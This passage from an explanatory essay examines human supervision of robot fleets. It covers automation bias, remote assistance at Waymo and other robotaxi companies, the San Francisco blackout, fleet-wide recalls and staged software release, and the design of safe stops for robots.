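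Professionals show the same bias as these students, who had little training and nothing at stake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right one 80 per cent of the time, and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 per cent for the least experienced and 46 per cent for the most experienced.

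In a 2018 experiment that comes closer to supervising a robot, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself faultlessly around a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one of the drivers crashed, although they were looking at the object and had noticed it in time. They apparently expected the car to avoid it.

People who supervise several machines must also divide their attention. In 2007 Missy Cummings, the critic of meaningful human control, and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, they did significantly worse on all three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance begins to drop once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

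Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one person could supervise a swarm of 100 ground and flying robots in American military exercises. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. A swarm can complete its mission even if several robots drop out, so this finding conflicts with the Navy result less than it seems to. A taxi company cannot accept the loss of even one car if it has stopped on a level crossing with a passenger inside.

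### What remote assistants may do

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies questions about remote assistance. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Several later gave his staff further figures on delays, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | What its assistants may do | One-way delay in milliseconds | Where they work |
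|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | 100–140 (500 at worst) | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
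| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 at worst | United States |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla said that its staff may drive a car remotely to rescue it in ordinary service. They may take over only when the car is almost stationary. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder, but the company said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

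According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, which works out at about 43 vehicles each. No assistant watches a particular car. When a car sends a question, the system assigns it to a free assistant with the right certificate, who answers and returns to the pool. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how the car should get around an obstacle. A separate American team deals with collisions and the police. Around half of the assistants were in the Philippines, which soon became a political issue.

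In its reply to Markey, Waymo said a car receives an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene. It also said the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before anyone answers.

Markey's report discusses network delays at length and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Network delays matter much less for remote assistance. At 40 mph, a car travels about 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but about 90 metres in 5 seconds. If an answer takes seconds, no assistant can prevent an imminent collision, however fast the network is, and Waymo says its requests are not meant for that. Cities should worry instead about how long a stopped car has to wait for a free assistant.

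Outsiders cannot estimate that delay from the letters, because all seven companies declined to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since most requests need no answer. That may be true, but outsiders also need the number to work out how close 70 people are to the most requests they can handle.

The companies were more open about working hours. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla's assistants typically spend seven and a half hours of each shift in their seats. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours, with breaks. These rules cannot be judged without knowing how busy the assistants are, which the companies also did not disclose.

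### The assistant who answered "No"

Markey also asked about incidents that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. Waymo treated its answer as confidential. Two weeks later, the NTSB published its preliminary account of the 12 January school-bus incident in Austin.

Just before eight on a clear morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo car drove on, and the car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

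The car detected the situation well and received the answer without trouble. The remote assistant misunderstood the scene or perhaps misread the question. The assistant was in Michigan, so working from overseas cannot explain the mistake.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his report says that this incident casts doubt on their claim. The companies are probably right about advice that the car can check for itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car can see the cyclist and wait, as one of Waymo's cars does in a video the company has published. But a car asks whether a bus has its signals on because it is unsure, so it cannot reliably check the reply itself.

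Waymo could ask a second assistant when a wrong answer might kill someone. Two assistants are less likely to both make a mistake than one is to make it alone, and waiting another half a minute behind a school bus does little harm. Each of these questions would need two answers instead of one, so this would work only if Waymo had enough assistants.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a simple formula in 2003 for how many robots one person can handle. They called this number the fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it:

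fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Waymo keeps its real request rate secret, so this example uses an invented one. If each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the neglect time is 59.5 minutes and the interaction time is half a minute. One assistant can then handle 120 cars, and the fleet keeps 25 assistants busy on average.

If the questions arrive independently of one another, the number of busy assistants varies by about 5 either side of 25. A company with 70 on duty would almost never keep a car waiting. It could reasonably conclude from years of such data that it had far more staff than it needed.

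Now suppose an event across the whole service area makes the cars ask questions six times as often. The fan-out drops to 20, and the company needs 150 assistants. Its 70 can answer 140 questions a minute, but 300 arrive. If the cars keep driving and asking while they wait, the backlog keeps growing by 160 questions a minute. If they stop until they get an answer, the backlog levels off after about half an hour, because stopped cars ask no new questions. By then roughly 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are standing still, and each waits about 11 minutes for a reply.

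The formula fails here because it assumes that robots need help at different times. One person can look after 120 cars if that is true, but if they all need her at once, she can still help only one at a time, and the last car waits an hour. Cummings and others later added waiting times to the formula, including time spent in the queue and time lost before the operator notices a robot. This makes the estimate more realistic, but somebody still has to guess how often robots will need help at the same time.

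A company could employ 150 assistants all the time, but 125 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could also keep fewer cars on the road when its assistants are busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and will make fewer taxis available if necessary. Or the company could make its vehicles less dependent on the assistants. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

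### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but a car could also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. A car waiting for that confirmation was at step 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine has a plan but a person must approve it first.

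This worked for about five hours. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars met dark traffic signals from around noon without notable problems. At about 3 pm it began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. At about 5:55 pm Waymo stopped taking passengers and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

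The filing gives figures that Waymo had at first kept confidential. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and erratic drivers, so it overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

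*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars were blocking public transport. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 pm a dispatcher phoned Waymo because one of its cars was blocking a fire crew on the way to a burning building, and the dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes later.

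Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one stayed on the phone for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At a later hearing before the city's supervisors, Waymo apologised and explained that the surge of requests from cars to their remote assistants had also slowed its answers on the first responders' line, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

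SFMTA admits that its records cannot separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout itself. Most emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars. The records probably also miss some incidents, because staff were too busy to write them down.

Waymo's explanation is incomplete. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if the cars had asked about every signal, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer could have dealt with all the questions in about 50 minutes. So the answers must have taken longer, or fewer assistants were available for that kind of question, or the cars asked about many other things as well. Any of these is plausible in a gridlocked city after dark. Waymo did not tell the commission how many requests arrived or how many people were there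 to answer them.

Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their confirmation requests at dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo described the old confirmation rule as a precaution from its early days that no longer suited the size of its fleet. These changes are sensible for the next blackout, but they would help less in an earthquake, when cars might request guidance on rubble, fallen wires and people walking in the road.

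Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who often criticises the industry, said in a Reuters report republished by Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Cummings said in the same report that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, and both want extra permits for large fleets. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real question is whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together.

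More assistants might not have cleared every jam. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that pictures from the blackout show Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. Somebody would have had to move them in the right order, which is difficult when each car sends a separate request to whichever assistant is free.

Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. That claim is hard to accept after a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, especially since the city had already had a smaller version of the problem. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

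### Robots that ask only when an attempt is failing

Waymo's cars sometimes ask for confirmation even when they could confidently go ahead. Robots that asked for help only when they detected trouble would need fewer human supervisors. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way for robot arms that learn household tasks by imitating people.

The researchers first demonstrated each task 50 times by remote control. While an arm attempts the task, a program compares the attempt so far with every demonstration. It calculates the cheapest way of matching the moments of one to the moments of the other, where a pair of moments costs more the less alike they look to the arm's software. The cost of the closest match becomes the warning score:

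score = lowest matching cost over all the demonstrations

If the score rises above a threshold that most successful attempts stay below, the system adds the arm to a queue and assigns the next free person to the arm that has waited longest. The arm moves back to an earlier position, and a person restores the scene, for example by standing a fallen mug upright. The person then guides the arm through the difficult part, and the recording becomes training data.

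Yu and colleagues tested the warning program on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report that the warnings were nearly 95 per cent accurate on average, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failures that raised a warning and the share of successes that did not. Results varied widely by task. In one comparison, the program caught 98 per cent of the failures with the marbles but 78 per cent of those with the mug.

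The arms also needed less help as they learned. After two rounds of retraining, the share of the work that needed human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA. It fell by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier system that needs someone to watch the robot the whole time. ARMADA started from a higher share because moving back and starting again takes up people's time.

These are good results for a laboratory, but they come from four tasks, with 30 test attempts per task in each round. At most three arms worked at once, in 20-minute sessions. The program could also be late, since it reacts only after an attempt has begun to go wrong. A late request for help is acceptable when a robot is handling a towel, but not when a car has already started to pass a school bus.

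Even when people have time to intervene, robots that ask for help less often can leave some failures unnoticed. If an arm drops the mug without raising a warning, nobody comes to help. The researchers can lower the threshold to catch more of these failures, but then the arms will also request help with attempts that would have succeeded, and the queue will grow. A household robot company would have to choose that threshold for thousands of homes at once. If an update then made all of its robots worse at holding mugs, they would join the queue together, as the taxis did in San Francisco.

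## Finding and correcting an error across a fleet

If an update makes thousands of household robots worse at holding mugs, another update can fix them all. The operator can copy a correction to every robot it runs, including robots that have never met the problem. People can't pass on what they learn this way. When one driver discovers that a road floods, other drivers have to find out from a sign, a news report or by driving into the water themselves. Because shared software spreads errors and corrections equally well, the harm from an error depends largely on how long the operator takes to correct it.

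### A simple estimate of the harm

A rough formula separates the time before an operator understands an error from the time it then needs to correct it:

H = k + N × x × T

H is the total number of harmful events, and k is the number that occur before the operator recognises a pattern. After that, each of the N robots produces an average of x harmful events a day until the correction arrives T days later.

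The company whose 4,000 delivery robots mistake wet concrete for good pavement loses about 1.1 of them a day. If it recognises the pattern after five losses and needs another 30 days to correct the software, it loses 5 + 33 = 38 robots in total. Recognising the pattern after two losses would save three robots, and halving the correction time would save 16.

Better incident reporting lowers k. Staged release lowers N while a new program is unproven. Narrowing the operating domain lowers x, for example by keeping robots off streets where a builder has a permit to pour concrete. Faster engineering lowers T, as does replaying past events in simulation if that lets engineers check a correction sooner.

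The second term grows with the fleet, so a company that doubles its fleet has to correct errors twice as fast to keep that part of the harm constant. If Waymo grows from about 4,500 cars to the 20,000 it reportedly plans, it will have to correct them more than four times as fast. Errors do show up sooner in a large fleet, however. A fleet of 4,000 robots would have its fifth loss within five days, while a fleet of 40 would take about 15 months.

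The formula assumes that events arrive steadily, that each causes about the same harm, and that the correction works. Waymo's experience in 2026 gives reason to doubt the first and last assumptions.

### How much a test group can find

Suppose a new release contains an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles on average. If the occurrences are independent of each other, the chance of driving m miles without seeing one is:

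chance of no occurrence = e^(−m / 100,000)

where e is about 2.718. This chance drops to 5 per cent at about 300,000 miles, so a company that wants 95 per cent confidence of seeing the error has to drive three times the average distance between occurrences. A test group of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day gets there in 15 days. If the company gave the release to 4,000 cars at once, they would make the error about eight times on the first day.

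| The error occurs once in | Days for 100 cars to have a 95% chance of seeing it | Occurrences per day in 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 15 | 8 |
| 1 million miles | 150 | 0.8 |
| 10 million miles | 1,500 | 0.08 |

The company can add a middle stage of a thousand cars, which cover 3 million miles in 15 days. That is enough to reveal an error that occurs once in a million miles. Only the whole fleet can reveal the error in the last row within a reasonable time, and even 4,000 cars need about 38 days.

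Missing a rare error is often tolerable. The test group would need about four years to have a good chance of seeing the error in the last row once, but the whole fleet would make it about once every 12 days, which leaves some time to correct it. Missing it is not tolerable if each occurrence kills someone, because the error alone would then cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the rate for human drivers.

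A test group also exposes only the errors that its surroundings can trigger, so 15 dry days in Phoenix cannot show how the robots handle floods. Even when an error occurs during the test, engineers may not recognise it. If the old release made the same mistake half as often, they might see six occurrences where they expected three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

California's minimum for new operators is much lower than 300,000 miles. A manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A single phase of 50,000 miles has only a 39 per cent chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 100,000 miles.

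The minimum is a condition for a permit, though, and companies together drive much more. The California State Assembly counts over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. But several companies drove those miles using many successive software releases, and miles driven by an old release are only partial evidence about a new one.

### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's cars had been able to use freeways for less than a year, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, when the company recalled 3,871 of its driving systems for entering construction zones. Waymo submitted one version of its report to NHTSA on 17 June 2026, before it had finished the correction, and a fuller one on 2 July. Together they give this sequence:

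| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more cars in Phoenix do the same |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins a series of meetings, and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
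| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time until Waymo has found and addressed the causes |
| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the problem and asks for more information |
| 8 June | The board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the update |

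In the June version Waymo promised little more than software improvements and "additional operational protocols". By July it had told NHTSA that the new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo had also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. These last two measures help only once a car is in a zone, so Waymo evidently expected that some cars would still enter them.

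The cars began returning to freeways nine days after the first updates. Unless its employees were testing the software in freeway construction zones, Waymo probably learned little about them in those nine days, because its driverless cars were not using freeways. An operator that keeps its robots out of the conditions where an error occurs protects people from the error but also stops collecting evidence about it.

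The correction did not end the problem. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made a change on 6 November meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. InsideEVs had expected vans with Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system to avoid the problem, but the November recall covered both generations. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of that month.

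That makes 24 recorded entries in seven months, with no reported injuries. The June software may still have helped, but checking this would require comparing entries per freeway mile before and after the update, and Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for those periods.

### What earlier action would have prevented

Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a company that put safety first would have begun investigating on 11 April and halted the affected driving without waiting for more incidents. The halt would have prevented the five entries of 19 April. If it had lasted until the June software was ready, it would also have prevented the seven in May. It would not have prevented the November entries, because the cars already had the June software by then.

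Koopman wrote after all 13 spring entries were known. A company with thousands of cars sees odd events every day, and it could hardly run a service if it withdrew from freeways after each one. But it can sort events by the harm they could have done. If a taxi stops too far from the kerb, the company can wait for a tenth report. A car that drives at speed into a place where people are working on foot could kill several of them. The first such car is good evidence about the others because they run the same software, so a company should act on errors like this at k = 1.

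The Phoenix and Bay Area entries also had different immediate causes. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs into zones planned in advance, a problem that better information about closures can help with. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. In April the committee could have asked why cars had missed those signs, or more broadly what else might lead a car into a closed lane. Answering the broader question would have taken longer and kept freeway service suspended for more weeks, but it had a better chance of preventing the May entries.

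Blocking a stretch of road for the rest of the fleet after one car entered a closure there would have been simpler, and might have helped even without a diagnosis. Entries came in groups of five, seven and three on single days, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101. If the first entry had triggered a block within a minute or two, later cars could have taken another road, and T for that closure would have been a matter of minutes. This measure depends on detecting the first entry, and it would not stop cars following close behind.

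### Floods and smoke

Waymo acted much faster on the San Antonio flood, which happened on the day its committee first met about Phoenix. According to its report to NHTSA, Waymo had its weather and map restrictions in place the same day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. In the formula, k was 1 and T was less than a day.

Even so, CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were still entering flooded streets. The restrictions covered only faster roads, and the May floods may have been on slower ones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* counts the April flood as the second such incident in San Antonio within a month, so Waymo may also have had an earlier warning. If the earlier incident involved the same fault, acting on it could have saved the car that the water later swept away.

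A staged release would have had little chance of finding this error. Waymo said it provided over half a million trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026), so a release to 100 cars would have covered only about 13,000 of them, mostly in dry weather. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

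Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a far smaller fleet and took longer to act. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car drove into a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and there were no cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it as it reversed out. Zoox found no other event of this kind, decided on 7 July to issue a recall, and updated all 105 cars on 15 July.

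| Recall | Vehicles | Recorded events before the first restriction | From first event to first restriction | From first event to recall decision | From first event to completed software update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zones | 3,871 | 6 | 9 days or more | 58 days | 79 days |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Same day | 4 days | Not complete by 11 May |
| Smoke (Zoox) | 105 | 1 | 17 days or more | 17 days | 25 days |

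Zoox strengthened its measures for avoiding fires only after deciding on the recall. It could have strengthened them on 21 June, though in hindsight this would have prevented nothing.

The same delay would be much riskier for a larger fleet. The Zoox software had been on public roads for 58 days when a car running it encountered the smoke. If all 105 cars were in use throughout, that is one event in about 6,100 car-days. At this rate, Zoox could expect 0.4 further events in the 25 days before its update, while a fleet of 4,488 cars could expect 18. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but the ratio between the two fleets' expected events does not depend on it. As Zoox grows, it will have to restrict its cars sooner after each event.

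### Narrowing the domain until a correction is ready

Koopman also criticizes quick restrictions in general. He counts three that failed at Waymo, for floods, construction zones and stopped school buses, although the school-bus measure was a software change. The Straits Times reports that most of the school-bus violations now under federal review came after Waymo said it had deployed its fix. Koopman concludes that operators should not assume they can track every hazard in real time.

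Selective restrictions have a poor record at Waymo. In April the company limited its freeway driving and its driving near possible floods, and on 6 November it limited its cars' exposure to closed lanes. More incidents followed each time. Taking all driverless cars off freeways reliably prevents freeway errors for as long as it lasts, without anyone having to predict where lanes will be closed.

Withdrawing a fleet completely from freeways makes trips longer and moves some of the driving to city streets. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on other roads, so the switch could add ordinary crashes even as it removes a rare danger. When the danger is to workers in a closed lane, a withdrawal of a few weeks still looks worthwhile, but a year would be harder to justify.

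### Learning about events that cause no crash

An operator cannot count events it does not know about. American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and the California State Assembly gives a total of 927 in twelve months. But Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 cases in autumn when its vehicles entered closed lanes, so a crash count would have missed all of them.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking among the new data that companies must report. Companies must also send details of an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it is a serious case marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

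Data on hard braking could reveal an event like Zoox's, but a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may not brake at all. The car's own records can make this look like an ordinary trip, because the same software that made the mistake would have to detect it. Operators therefore need information from outside the car. They could compare their cars' routes with road agencies' closure lists every night and treat any overlap as a possible event.

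Passengers can also help find errors. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May with police behind it, told CBS News that he saw the signs and lights while the car sped up. An operator that reads such complaints the same evening can start investigating before its engineers have found anything in the data.

Other companies can also learn from an event if they hear of it. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI, created its record of the 13 spring entries on 19 June, two days after Waymo's filing and 69 days after the first entry. Until a company discloses such events, its rivals may have the same weakness without knowing it. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others since 1976 and publishes them without names. A similar scheme for robots could let each operator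 test its software against errors that others have reported.

### Replaying past events

Engineers can test a correction against a past event by feeding the recorded sensor data to the new software and checking whether it makes a better decision. The recording is reliable only until the new software acts differently from the old. If the recorded car drove between traffic cones and the simulated car brakes, a driver behind it would have to brake too, but the recording shows that driver carrying on. A second program must therefore simulate the driver's reaction, and errors in that program can make a bad correction look good.

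Engineers can also vary the scene by spacing the cones farther apart, knocking some over, adding rain or removing the warning sign, which turns 13 real entries into thousands of simulated ones. Without these variations, the software may handle those 13 places but fail at others.

In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the company's software on reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. They put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The result supports the company's claim that its cars avoid common human mistakes. But these crashes were caused by people, so they include few of the errors that only the software would make, such as driving between cones to avoid another hazard.

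Simulation is more reliable for preventing old errors from returning. An operator can keep every past event as a test and run all the tests on each new release before any robot receives it. This takes hours of computing instead of weeks of driving. If a correction for smoke made cars worse at noticing cones, the release could fail a test within a day, provided the collection includes a suitable cone scene.

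### CrowdStrike and the risk of a hurried update

A correction is new software and can contain a new error. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how much damage a fast update can do. CrowdStrike's security program starts with Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company updated it with new versions of the program and with small files describing the latest methods of attack. It tested new versions in stages and let customers delay them, but it sent the small files to everyone at once because attackers move quickly and the files seemed harmless.

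On 19 July one of these files required the program to read a twenty-first item of data, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the last item, so the program had never had to read it. This time it tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because the check was also designed for 21 items.

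CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, much faster than software has been fixed in any robot recall. About 8.5 million computers had crashed anyway, because nearly every computer that loaded the file failed at once. If the company had first sent it to 1 per cent of them and waited an hour, the number would have been nearer 85,000. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged release for these files too.

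Robot operators face the same choice between speed and testing. Waymo had eight closed-lane incidents in 37 days, or about 0.2 a day, so testing a correction for 15 days would allow roughly three more. If skipping the test let through a new error that occurs once in 100,000 miles, and the company took five days to notice and reverse it, a fleet of 4,000 cars would make that error about 40 times. If both kinds of error do similar harm, testing first is better when the chance that the correction introduces such an error exceeds about 8 per cent.

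If the cars stay off freeways during the test, waiting causes no closed-lane incidents, so the company can test for as long as it needs and lose only money and convenience. This is the best argument for setting broad limits on the cars' operating domain early, even when the engineers expect to finish a correction within days.

An operator can also keep the previous release on every robot and return to it if the new one fails. This works well for an update that adds a feature but less well for a correction, because going back restores the original error. The operator may therefore have to narrow the domain again at the same time.

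Going back to the previous release also requires a robot that can still receive commands. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed could not stay running long enough to download the replacement, so technicians had to delete the file from them one at a time. A faulty update could do the same to household robots in thousands of homes. Makers can guard against this with a small separate program that restores the previous release when the main software keeps crashing. They should change that program as rarely as possible, because an error in it would be the hardest to correct.

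## Stopping robots that pursue a goal

Until a correction is ready, an operator may want to stop its robots altogether. A stop button works well for a machine bolted to a factory floor. A robot that walks, flies or drives in traffic is harder to stop safely, and stopping a thousand of them at once can itself cause harm.

### Ordinary stop functions

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

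- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on, so that it can hold its position.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power might start moving again. Cutting the power at once is simplest, but a fast arm may keep moving or drop its load. Many robot arms therefore have brakes that electricity holds open. When the power goes off, springs clamp the joints.

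An emergency button should be able to stop the robot without the control software, since the software may be what has gone wrong. In a typical stop circuit, current flowing through the button holds a relay closed, which lets power reach the motors. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so the relay opens and the motors lose power, even if the software is commanding full speed. A cut wire also interrupts the current, so this common fault stops the machine instead of disabling the button. Builders usually install two such circuits in case one relay sticks closed.

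A "watchdog" can stop the machine without anyone pressing a button. The control software has to send a pulse every fraction of a second, and a separate timer stops the machine if no pulse arrives. This detects a crashed program, but not one that is running normally while the machine does something dangerous, such as stacking boxes against a fire door.

### Robots with no harmless "off"

A humanoid stays upright by adjusting its joints many times a second, so it falls if someone cuts its power. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 25 km/h. A limp collapse would be gentler, but the robot could still land on a child. A drone that loses power 50 metres up reaches the ground in a little over three seconds. A car that loses power in traffic may be unable to steer to the roadside, and other drivers may run into it, as some ran into stopped taxis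 in Wuhan.

| Robot | If the power goes | A suitable safe state | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse shelf carrier | Comes to a halt | Standing still, clear of exits | Brakes |
| Humanoid | Falls | Sitting or kneeling, with nothing in its hands | Balance, joints and several seconds of power |
| Drone | Falls | On the ground, away from people | Rotors, position sensors and a battery reserve |
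| Driverless car | May be stuck in its lane | Parked outside the traffic lanes | Steering, brakes, some sensors and a battery reserve |

Every robot in the table except the shelf carrier has to carry out a manoeuvre to reach a safe state. The maker has to reserve enough energy and working parts for this manoeuvre, and ideally include a small separate computer that can perform it if the main computer fails.

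Whether a state is safe also depends on the surroundings. A humanoid kneeling in a corridor is usually harmless but blocks the way out in a fire. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems in general, and defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them.

### How many stopped cars block a city

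Every taxi in a fleet follows the same rule about when to stop, so the fleet can repeat a bad stop just as it can repeat a bad turn. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) asked whether robotaxis should optimise for traffic flow or for citizens' safety. These goals are hard to separate because citizens' safety depends partly on ambulances getting through traffic.

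Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, estimated how many stopped cars it takes to block a city. They had hackers in mind, who disable many cars at the same moment while the other drivers try to get around them. Stopped cars block a road when they stand so nearly side by side that nobody can weave between them. If a two-lane road has n stopped cars in each lane, there are n × n pairs that might do this. With q as the chance that a given pair does:

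chance that the road is blocked = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²)

Vivek and colleagues count a pair as blocking if the cars' centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road. On a one-kilometre road, q is then about 0.028. The chance of a blocked road is 22 per cent with three stopped cars in each lane, 64 per cent with six and 98 per cent with twelve. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of n, halving the number of stopped cars can cut the risk by more than half.

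They then applied the model to a street map of Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces, and many places lost access to hospitals and fire stations. In medium traffic, 13 cars per kilometre is roughly 30 per cent of all cars on the road. At about 20 stopped cars per kilometre, almost every road was blocked.

No robotaxi fleet is large enough for this. In the model, Manhattan as a whole stayed well connected with up to about 2,500 disabled cars. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has a little over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, which is a larger area. But in one run with 2,500 disabled cars, over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park were blocked. The model also places the stopped cars at random, while real taxis gather where the passengers are.

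### The taxis stranded on 4 July 2026

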